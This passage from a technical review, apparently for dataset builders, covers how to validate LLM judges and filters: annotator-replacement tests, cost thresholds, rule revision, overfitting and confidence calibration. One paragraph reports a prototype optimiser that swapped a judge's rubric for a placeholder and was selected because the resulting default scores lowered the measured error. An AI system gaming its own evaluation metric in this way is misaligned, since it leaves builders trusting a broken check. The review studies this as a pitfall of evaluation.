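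Hojel and colleagues also applied the result more widely than they had tested it. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o as reference models for all 12 categories, but they didn't compare GPT-4o with the six people, and people had labelled only four of the categories. Technical correctness wasn't one of those four. Experts probably matter most in that category, and DeepSeek-V3's kappa with the reference models was lowest there, at about 0.60. I don't think the comparison justifies skipping experts when a filter has to judge whether medical or engineering text is correct.

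### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For labels such as keep and reject, it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the LLM, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
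2. Count the items on which the LLM does at least as well as that person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both. As shares of all items, these are the two advantage probabilities.
3. Test whether the LLM's probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance ε, using a paired t-test.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
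5. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the LLM is than the annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the LLM and the excluded expert are compared on 100 items. The LLM is closer to the other annotators on 8, the expert is closer on 12, and they tie on 80, so the expert leads by 4 percentage points. The LLM wins with ε = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.0003) but not with ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09).

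The choice of ε can therefore decide whether an LLM passes. Across the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, nearly every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Using the largest ε when the annotators are experts makes sense because experts are expensive, but they tend to be needed where mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value, and builders of a medical filter should probably choose a much smaller one.

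At the suggested settings, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o failed on a sample of 120 expert comparisons. The failure may partly reflect the small sample. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on this benchmark more often than the experts agreed with each other.

Skewed labels are a more serious problem for filters. If three experts agree perfectly that 90 of 100 items are good, a filter that accepts everything ties with each of them on those 90 and loses on the other 10, so it trails by only 10 points and passes easily with ε = 0.2. Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, using ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source, 89% of which were the top score. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed on these ratings,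 although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones. Anyone testing a filter should use the remedy Calderon and colleagues propose, which weights each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the 10 bad items count as much as the 90 good ones.

They also offer a version for builders who have only one expert. It tests whether the LLM matches that expert more closely than non-expert annotators do. This test would be easy to pass if the non-experts were very weak.

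### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label all the items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 datasets, 11 of which don't meet the requirements of such tests. The paper proposes another test, which needs at least three human labels per item but lets different people label different items. Three of the paper's six authors also worked on the earlier test.

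The test draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one label on each item with the LLM's and computes alpha again. The second alpha may be lower by a margin of at most 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). The test repeats this many times (300 in the experiments), and the LLM passes if it stays within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions.

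If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed alpha may fall to 0.56. Since the LLM supplies only one label in three, its own agreement with a typical annotator may fall to roughly 0.54. If the human alpha is 0.89, the margin is only about 0.01. The standard is stricter where people agree closely, which seems more sensible for filters than a fixed margin. Because alpha corrects for chance, a filter that accepts everything fails whenever the experts agree reasonably well about which items are bad.

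Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the LLM was more accurate than the people. With 100 items, 88% of the better LLMs passed, as did fewer than 5% of the worse ones. With 200 items, 98% of the better ones passed. At the same rate of false passes, more of the better LLMs passed this test than passed the Alternative Annotator Test.

They then tested 18 LLMs on the 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each could use its best prompting method. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since a model with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass, though binary labels such as keep and reject tend to require more. The best evidence that the test works outside simulations comes from a set of images with independently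 known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people on these images, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when the annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. The test also can't detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the annotators.

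For a project like OpsLLM, the labelling would take little time compared with the 20 person-hours that went into the seed set. At that project's pace, three experts could label 100 pairs in about two and a half hours of combined time, and 300 pairs in a little over seven.

### Working out a threshold from costs

Neither replacement test distinguishes between keeping a bad item and losing a good one. To decide how good a filter has to be, builders need to put a number on the harm each error does. The table assumes that losing a good item does as much harm as wasting one minute of an expert's time. It shows the total harm per 1,000 items, in expert-minutes, if keeping a bad item does as much harm as wasting 1, 5 or 20 minutes. The stricter filter loses 100 of the 900 good items but keeps only 10 of the 100 bad ones.

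| | Agreement | Bad item costs 1 | Bad item costs 5 | Bad item costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90% | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Filter in the example | 95% | 50 | 210 | 810 |
| Stricter filter | 89% | 110 | 150 | 300 |

The stricter filter has the lowest agreement of the three, lower even than accepting everything, but it is the best choice when keeping a bad item does more than three times as much harm as losing a good one. That ratio is plausible for a benchmark like Cho and Lee's, but the first column may be more realistic for general training text.

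The alternative to a filter is often to have experts read everything, which would take about 480 minutes per 1,000 items at OpsLLM's pace. A filter is good enough if its mistakes cost less than that:

(good items lost × cost of each) + (bad items kept × cost of each) < 480

If keeping a bad item wastes 20 minutes, the filter in the example can keep at most 23 bad items, because it already loses 10 minutes to discarded good ones. It keeps 40, so it fails. The stricter filter loses 100 minutes to discarded good items and can keep at most 18 bad items out of 100. It keeps 10, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 17%, so it passes even at the upper end. In practice the limits would be a little looser, because experts who read everything would also make some mistakes.

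## How are the filter's rules revised, and does revision help?

Builders whose filter makes too many serious mistakes can try changing its rules. They run the filter on the labelled items, collect the verdicts that differ from the experts', work out what went wrong, edit the rules and run the filter again. OpsLLM and MedFact both used a version of this loop, but neither compared the original and final rules on the same fresh items. Researchers who have made such comparisons report anything from a large gain to none.

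The hard part of revising the rules is working out why the filter and the expert disagreed. Suppose the filter accepts an answer that gives a command for restarting a server, but the expert has rejected it. If the rules don't cover the fault, the builders need a new rule. But the rules may already cover it and the model may have failed to apply them, or the expert may have clicked the wrong button. The expert may also know that the latest software no longer has that command, which can't be learned from the text. In those cases a new rule would do little good, and it might make the filter reject similar answers that are good.

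*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove such cases before revising anything. The work was done at Meta, where an LLM judge helps decide which code changes written by AI agents reach human reviewers. A change is labeled "good" if the team merged it and "bad" if the team abandoned it. A second model, the teacher, reads each change with its label and either explains the label using only information the judge will have or drops the change.

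One test of the teacher reversed a quarter of the labels in a set of 185 changes. The teacher dropped 13 of the 24 good changes mislabeled as bad, but only 16 of the 73 correctly labeled bad. It was much worse at catching the opposite error, keeping 19 of the 22 bad changes mislabeled as good. Overall, the share of wrong labels fell only from 25% to 20%. Builders who mainly want to keep flawed items out would still need a person to recheck the "good" labels.

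### Who edits the rules, and what they change

He et al. edited OpsLLM's rules by hand. Shahidi et al. used Claude Opus 4.7, which reads each disagreement alongside the judge's reasoning and proposes changes. A separate model call then applies them within a length limit. Each new reason to reject must come with a new reason to accept, because the rules can become increasingly strict when a reviser looks mostly at bad items that the filter accepted.

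*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool in which a person chooses the criteria and GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each one. The tool then keeps the version that best matches the person's own grades. On a set of product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical conversations, the two tools performed equally well, but each caught only a third of the bad outputs.

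Edits can change what the rules say, such as by narrowing a definition or adding a counterexample, or how the model has to answer, such as by asking for its reasons before its verdict. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tried both kinds with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges. For essay scoring, they added context and three scored example essays (one strong, one middling and one weak). On word choice in one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Builders who switch models therefore can't assume that their old edits still help.

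They also compared asking about each criterion in a separate call with asking about all of them at once. For checking whether a response followed its instructions, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.464 with separate calls and only 0.167 with a single call. The judges leaned heavily towards "yes" in the single call, and a filter that works through a long checklist in one prompt could accept too much for the same reason. Separate calls cost more, however, and in this experiment asking for one overall score gave a higher correlation than either method, at 0.536.

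### When experts change their standards

Rule fitting treats the expert labels as fixed, but experts may change their standards as they read. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to write checks for a program that picks out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common such outputs were, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

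In one study, participants needed criteria to grade outputs but discovered those criteria by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

If an expert's standard drifts during labeling, the seed set can end up with labels from two different standards. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 pairs and, after the first 300, decides that very short answers are acceptable. No sensible rule can match both the early and the late labels. A reviser who doesn't know about the change may invent a distinction that happens to separate them. The obvious remedy is to write down each change of standard and relabel the earlier pairs before fitting any rules. A short practice round would also help. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria and found it very useful,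 and another thought the tool should have made everyone look at 20 examples first.

If the experts relabel only the pairs on which the filter disagreed with them, agreement can rise without the filter improving. Suppose the filter matches 900 of 1,000 labels, and the experts review the other 100 and change 40 to match it. Agreement rises from 90% to 94%, although the filter hasn't changed. Some of the 40 changes may be real corrections, but in others the experts may have changed correct labels to match the filter. Nobody has checked the 900 for mistakes that the experts and the filter share. It is safer to mix the disputed pairs with a random sample of the rest and hide the filter's decisions from the experts.

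A study of nine people using a tool for up to 40 minutes is weak evidence of how far standards drift, and experts who start with detailed written rules may drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stabilised with more time, because they kept adapting to the outputs under review. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) suggests that standards also change between sessions. Researchers fitted an LLM evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas, and it predicted held-out ratings from the same round far better than an unfitted version did. In a later round, people rated the AI's ideas higher, but they also rated an unchanged control idea 0.44 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea, no gain remained, though the interval (−0.77 to 0.45) doesn't rule out a modest one. A held-out set labelled in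 the same session as the seed set can't reveal this drift, because both reflect the same standard.

Experts may also disagree from the start about what a rule means. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five experts whether an AI assistant's answers stayed within its intended scope. One expert marked 1 answer out of 30 as falling short, and another marked 13. When this happens, the experts have to agree on a reading of the rule before anyone can fit a filter to it.

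### Where revision helped

AutoRefine offers the best evidence that revision helps. Shahidi and colleagues took 417 patches that an AI agent had written for Meta's code and labelled them by running tests, which 353 passed and 64 failed. They revised the judge's rules on 127 of the patches, used another 85 to choose among the resulting versions, and tested the chosen version on a final 85, of which 13 were failures. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, couldn't see the tests, but it could compare each patch with the one Meta had put into production.

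On the final 85 patches, revision raised Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught about eight of the 13 failures instead of six or seven, and wrongly flagged about four good patches instead of eight. Changing only the cut-off for the judge's scores did not achieve the same gain. With the old rules, the cut-off chosen on the training patches gave a pi of 0.33, and even the best possible cut-off, chosen using the test answers, gave only 0.42.

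Part of the gain may come from a poor starting point. A simpler version of the judge, which just returned pass or fail, already had a pi of 0.46 before revision, and revision raised it only to 0.54. After revision, this judge caught 73% of the failures, up from 38%, but about half of the patches it flagged were good, up from a fifth. The test set contained few failures, and the researchers ran each revision loop only once, so the exact figures could easily have come out differently.

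Revision helped much less when the judge could no longer see the production patch. Pi then reached only 0.35, and that figure is probably too high because it was measured on the patches used to choose the winning version. The missing information seems to be the cause. Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 patches, 36 of them failures, under the same conditions, and each team missed nearly all of the failures. If experts can't tell good items from bad ones from the information the filter gets, rewriting the rules won't help much.

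Shahidi and colleagues also revised a judge that Meta was already using for changes meant to make code run faster. The old rules dated from an earlier version of the agent that writes these changes. The labels recorded whether the team merged or abandoned each change. On 17 recent changes not used in the revision, pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 older ones, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02, which is no better than chance.

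These swings look large because the samples are small. The new rules got 13 of the 17 recent changes right instead of 10, and 8 of the 16 older ones instead of 12. Overall, the old rules were right on 22 of 33 and the new ones on 21. The argument for the new rules therefore assumes that future changes will resemble the recent ones, which is reasonable for a judge that has to keep up with a changing agent. The argument is weaker for a fixed corpus, where rules revised on pairs from software manuals might do worse on pairs from forums. A single overall agreement rate could hide this, but builders can check by reporting agreement separately for each source.

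Other reported gains are smaller. Granqvist and colleagues added expert-labelled examples to their judge's prompt, and its agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. They used only 20 items to choose the examples and 10 to test the judge, so the gain comes from a handful of ratings. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) selected rules by how well they accounted for human preferences between answers. This raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and four sources of rules.

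### Where revision did not help

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of work on a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The judge had been too generous. For example, it gave a 4 for robustness to a program with a memory leak that would eventually crash it, while the human expert gave the program a 1. The revisions tightened the definitions, capped the score of any code with certain serious defects, and told the model to check its reasoning. The table gives the number of directories on which the judge's score exactly matched the reference.

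| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rules | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the content of the rules did not improve agreement. Changing the order of the output then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the scoring rules unchanged. A plausible explanation is that a model writes its answer in sequence, so if it gives the score first, it can only use the reasons that follow to justify that score.

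But 9.3 points is only five directories, and the gain over the original rules is three. Even if every verdict that changed between rounds 5 and 6 changed for the better, five changes would all go the same way by chance about one time in 16. The drop in average error makes a real improvement more likely.

The reference scores are a more serious weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so most of the table measures how well one model agrees with another. If the labelling model also scored code with hidden defects too high, an edit that brought the judge closer to the engineers would have lowered the judge's measured agreement. Wahi discloses all this and calls it a real weakness. The null result for rounds 2 to 5 is therefore only weak evidence that better-worded rules don't bring a judge closer to experts.

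Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement among judges can guide revision when there are no expert labels. Five judge models applied rules for rating news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way.

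On the news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses made almost no difference. But the judges came no closer to agreeing with the human experts. Their rank correlation with the expert ratings changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by a meaningful amount.

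The editor had no way of knowing which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts had in mind. For example, a rule might require an answer to be complete. Some judges might only expect the answer to address the question, while others also expect it to cover every exception. If the editor rewrites the rule to require every exception, the judges will agree more, but they will also be wrong more often if the experts only wanted the question answered. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. That would be easy for a filter with a seed set.

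The paper also reports that the official grading prompt for the medical conversations, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, matched the physicians' verdicts less well than the plain rules did (0.619 against 0.681 on a combined measure of precision and recall). This is weak evidence against putting reasons first, because the two prompts differ in other ways too, and the paper's sample outputs from the official format give the verdict first anyway. Builders who want the reasons first should check the order in the raw output.

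*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a single human-written rubric with more elaborate methods. In one of these, a model rewrote the rubric in greater detail. In another, a program called DSPy searched for better instructions and examples. The report tested five models on four sets of expert-graded texts and measured the average error as a share of the scoring scale.

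On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots go along with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the plain rubric, 0.436 with the rewritten one and 0.469 with the DSPy version. With GPT-4.1 mini, though, DSPy barely changed the error on HarmBench, and on student essays the rewritten rubrics mostly did about as well as the plain one. But DSPy rarely beat the plain rubric, and never by much.

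However, Dev and colleagues tuned DSPy on synthetic examples rather than expert-labelled items. One model wrote each response to earn a particular score, and they kept the example only if another model gave it that score. An expert then scanned the set for wrong labels. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts overfitted to these examples, which probably didn't closely resemble the real responses.

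There may also have been a more basic fault, because on a set of biology tasks four different models had exactly the same error, 0.188, and the same reported standard error with their DSPy prompts. This is hard to explain unless all four gave the same scores, perhaps a single score for everything. All five models were older ones that don't reason at length before answering. The comparison is a good warning against automatic optimisation on synthetic labels, but we can learn little from it about revising rules from real disagreements with experts.

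### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is the information used to make the edits. In AutoRefine's main experiment, the editor learned from reliable labels, and the judge had enough information about each case to apply what the editor had learned. Han and Kim's editor was given no human labels and Dev and colleagues' optimiser was given synthetic ones, so neither had much chance of learning what the experts wanted. In Wahi's experiment, a model produced most of the labels used to measure progress.

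How much revision helps also depends on the starting point. AutoRefine's gain was largest for the judge that began with the lowest agreement. The rubrics in the RAND comparison came from the original benchmarks, whose makers had written them carefully, so there was less to fix. A builder whose first rules are as coarse as OpsLLM's will probably gain more from revision than one who starts with a detailed marking guide.

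How much an edit helps also depends on how many items it can affect. A rule that limits the score of code with a memory leak, even a perfect one, might change the scores of only two or three of Wahi's 54 directories, whereas asking for reasons before the score affects all of them. Builders can estimate a rule's possible gain before writing it by counting how many of the current disagreements it would resolve.

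Wahi offers a different explanation, that a model can fail to follow written rules but has to produce its output in the required order. This fits Wahi's six rounds, but it can't be the full explanation, because AutoRefine's rewriting of the prompt improved agreement more than any change of cut-off could.

### Overfitting to the seed set

Rules can fit the seed set better than they fit other data, and one cause is luck. Suppose a builder tries ten versions of the rules, each of which would agree with the experts on 90% of all items. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average on a seed set of 100 items, and a little over 91% on a seed set of 1,000. Successive versions usually share most of their errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, make the same point about automatic prompt search, where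 the winning prompt's score is too high because it is the highest of many.

The other cause is rules that describe particular seed items. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length. A limit taken from a published standard will hold for new contracts, but one with the same wording may not if someone inferred it from three misjudged contracts that happened to exceed a certain length. The test is whether the rule would still be correct if every item in the set were replaced.

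Researchers have found both severe overfitting and hardly any. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 model outputs for tuning a judge and another 108 for testing it. They revised the prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's agreement with their labels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.555 on the tuning outputs but 0.350 on the test outputs. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.712 and 0.711. The researchers had shaped the prompt around DeepSeek's mistakes, so the tuning outputs were probably almost as good a test of Kimi as fresh ones, though Kimi may also simply be the better judge.

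By contrast, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) used an automatic loop to refine prompts on 150 hospital discharge notes and found nearly the same results on 150 held-out notes. But these results measure how often differently worded prompts gave the same answer, not how often the answers were right.

Wahi's code judge shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a gap. With the same prompt, it matched the reference on 80% of a 15-directory tuning set but only 51.9% of all 54 directories, which works out to 12 of the 15 and about 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But engineers had scored the 15 and a model had scored the 39, so the drop also reflects a change in who did the scoring. The 80% figure is also very rough, with a confidence interval from 55% to 93%.

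Limits on editing can prevent some overfitting. When Wahi automated the revision of prompts for reviewing contracts, a mechanical check rejected any revision with more than two edited instructions or more than one new example, unless the prompt needed restructuring. Examples had to be synthetic reconstructions, because a copied example can teach the model only that one case. A reviewing model also checked for runs of about ten or more words taken from a training case. Acharya and colleagues let builders lock sections of a prompt, such as the output format. They also penalise versions that grow longer.

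Automatic revision also needs a check for breakage. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a default score of 3 for everything. That score happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the empty rubric.

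Builders need a held-out set to test whether the final rules work on new items, since none of these limits shows that. Ideally, they also have a separate batch for choosing among versions, as Shahidi and colleagues had. Items from the same document should stay in the same batch, as in Han and Kim's split, because near-copies on both sides of a split make the final test too easy.

The held-out set also has to be large enough to show a difference. After one of Wahi's revisions to a contract-review prompt, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged prompt could shift the result by one, though Wahi considers the match between the two gains unlikely to be a coincidence. A few hundred items would be much more convincing. If the rules do poorly on the held-out set and the builders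 use those results to revise them, the set is no longer held out, and they need to label a new one.

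## Can the filter's stated confidence be trusted?

A filter with well-fitted rules still makes mistakes, and a confidence gate removes them only if the filter's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. In most tests, LLM judges' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. Their confidence scores can still be useful for a gate, but their usefulness depends heavily on the task, and newer models have changed this less than one might expect.

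### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to return one with its verdict, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a level such as High. This stated confidence is available from any model and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the filter.

Builders can also use the probability of the verdict token as the confidence. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the difference between its scores for "accept" and "reject" determines the confidence. If these scores are a and r, the probability of accepting is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʳ), the probability of rejecting is the remainder, and the confidence is the larger of the two.

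Many commercial models do not return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 returns them only with reasoning switched off, according to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026). Even when the probabilities are available, they may be useless. In an experiment in *VERDI*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote an analysis and a verdict in a fixed format, and over 99% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999, probably because the model had already reached a conclusion in its analysis and the verdict token only repeated it.

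A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of answers that match the majority as the confidence. If eight of ten runs return "accept", the confidence is 80%. This needs no special access, but it multiplies the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake in all ten runs still gets a confidence of 100%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) varies the prompt instead. The model judges each item five times, each time after seeing five example verdicts from a different human annotator. Its confidence is the average of the resulting probabilities, which falls when these "simulated annotators" disagree. The method needs token probabilities, but builders without them could count the model's five verdicts as votes.

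A probe is a small statistical model that uses the judge's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text, to predict whether a verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* fits a linear probe to the activations at the last token. This requires access to the activations, which the usual commercial services don't provide. It also requires labelled verdicts, and the paper's training and test data came from about 23,000 labelled comparisons, far more than a typical seed set.

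### Calibration error and ranking

Suppose a filter gives ten verdicts, seven of them right, and states only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 points |
| 85% | 5 | 2 | 45 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the verdicts gives an expected calibration error of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.25.

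AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here, seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs. The five right verdicts at 95% have higher confidence than all three wrong ones, which gives 15 wins. The two right verdicts at 85% tie with all three wrong ones, and these six ties count as 3 wins. The AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86.

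A gate that requires 95% confidence would keep five verdicts, all of them right. If the builders replaced "95%" with "100%" and "85%" with "40%", the calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay the same and the gate would keep the same five verdicts. The filter described earlier that attaches 70% to every verdict also has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

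For a gate, how well the scores rank items therefore matters more than their exact values. Builders with expert labels can work out how often answers scored at 95% are right, but that doesn't fix a poor ranking. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, for much the same reason. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. That makes sense for someone who reads a single chatbot answer and has no labels to compare it with, but builders with a seed set can check the scores against expert labels.

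Builders need to measure the filter's calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Builders should also check accuracy above their chosen threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a filter uses only one.

### GPT-4-turbo in 2024

Jung and colleagues compared several confidence measures on AlpacaEval, where the judge model has to choose which of two chatbot answers most human annotators preferred. GPT-4-turbo chose correctly on 72% to 73% of the pairs whichever measure they used.

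| Confidence measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Five prompts with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

GPT-4-turbo's calibration error of 0.215 means that it stated about 94% confidence on average, if its stated confidence was too high at every level. The low AUROC was the worse problem for a gate. If the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, keeping the more confident half of the verdicts would raise accuracy from 72% to only about 75% with stated confidence, but from 73% to about 86% with simulated annotators.

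When the example verdicts had random labels (third row of the table), the method still achieved more than three-quarters of its improvement over token probability on AlpacaEval, on both measures. Most of that improvement therefore did not come from imitating real people, and seems to have come from averaging over several different prompts. On a second dataset, of summaries, random labels barely improved the ranking (from 0.731 to 0.734), while real labels raised it to 0.755.

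GPT-4-turbo is very old, and AlpacaEval tests agreement about preferences, on which people often differ. So the low AUROC for GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence is a poor guide to how a current model would do when checking an answer against a software manual.

### What newer judges show

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from mid-2025 or earlier on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The calibration error of stated confidence ranged from about 0.12 for the two best judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo.

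Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. So the scoring probably required more than picking the right answer, which would make the weaker models' stated confidence look less reliable than it was.

Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence above 90 would still have helped the stronger judges. The two best were right on about 77% of all pairs, but on 88% and 91% of the pairs that passed this gate, which were roughly two-thirds of the total. (These counts include any scores below 10, which should be rare.) GPT-4.1's accuracy would have risen from 63% to 83%, but only 38% of its verdicts would have passed. Mistral-Nemo gave very high confidence scores on 89% of the pairs and was right on only 20% of those.

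Hsiao tested ten proprietary models on a different task, checking whether a text is faithful to its source. The 2,700 examples included news summaries, meeting notes and answers based on retrieved documents. Three of the models also appear in Tian and colleagues' results:

| Judge | Calibration error, JudgeBench | Calibration error, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
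| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The two studies used different prompts and bins, but those differences probably don't explain gaps this large. The task seems to matter much more than the choice of model.

It also matters more than the model's age, at least for calibration. With a plain prompt, the average calibration error was 0.113 for the five older models and 0.110 for the five newer ones. The error rose from 0.080 to 0.127 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but fell from 0.177 to 0.131 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", although the first includes GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the second includes GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

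Hsiao then added a warning to the prompt ("You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations") and told the model to argue for both verdicts before deciding. The average error fell to 0.067 for the older models and 0.079 for the newer ones. The warning accounted for almost all of the drop. With the longer prompt, the average balanced accuracy of the newer models' verdicts rose by 0.7 points, while that of the older models' verdicts fell by 1.8.

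A lower calibration error doesn't prove that the new prompt filters better. A warning could reduce the error by pushing every score down, without improving the ranking. The scores did spread over more of the scale, leaving more possible thresholds, but Hsiao's measures don't include AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved.

Hsiao mainly claims that stated confidence now works better than token probability on newer models. On summaries, scores based on GPT models' stated confidence matched expert ratings better with each generation, while agreement fluctuated for scores based on token probabilities. This result is a good reason to try stated confidence first, especially since most newer models offer nothing else. However, it shows that the scores track summary quality, not that they can identify wrong verdicts.

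Three studies of question answering add some evidence on more recent models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash well calibrated on GPQA (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), which are now easy for such models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some about facts the models couldn't know. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, at 0.367.

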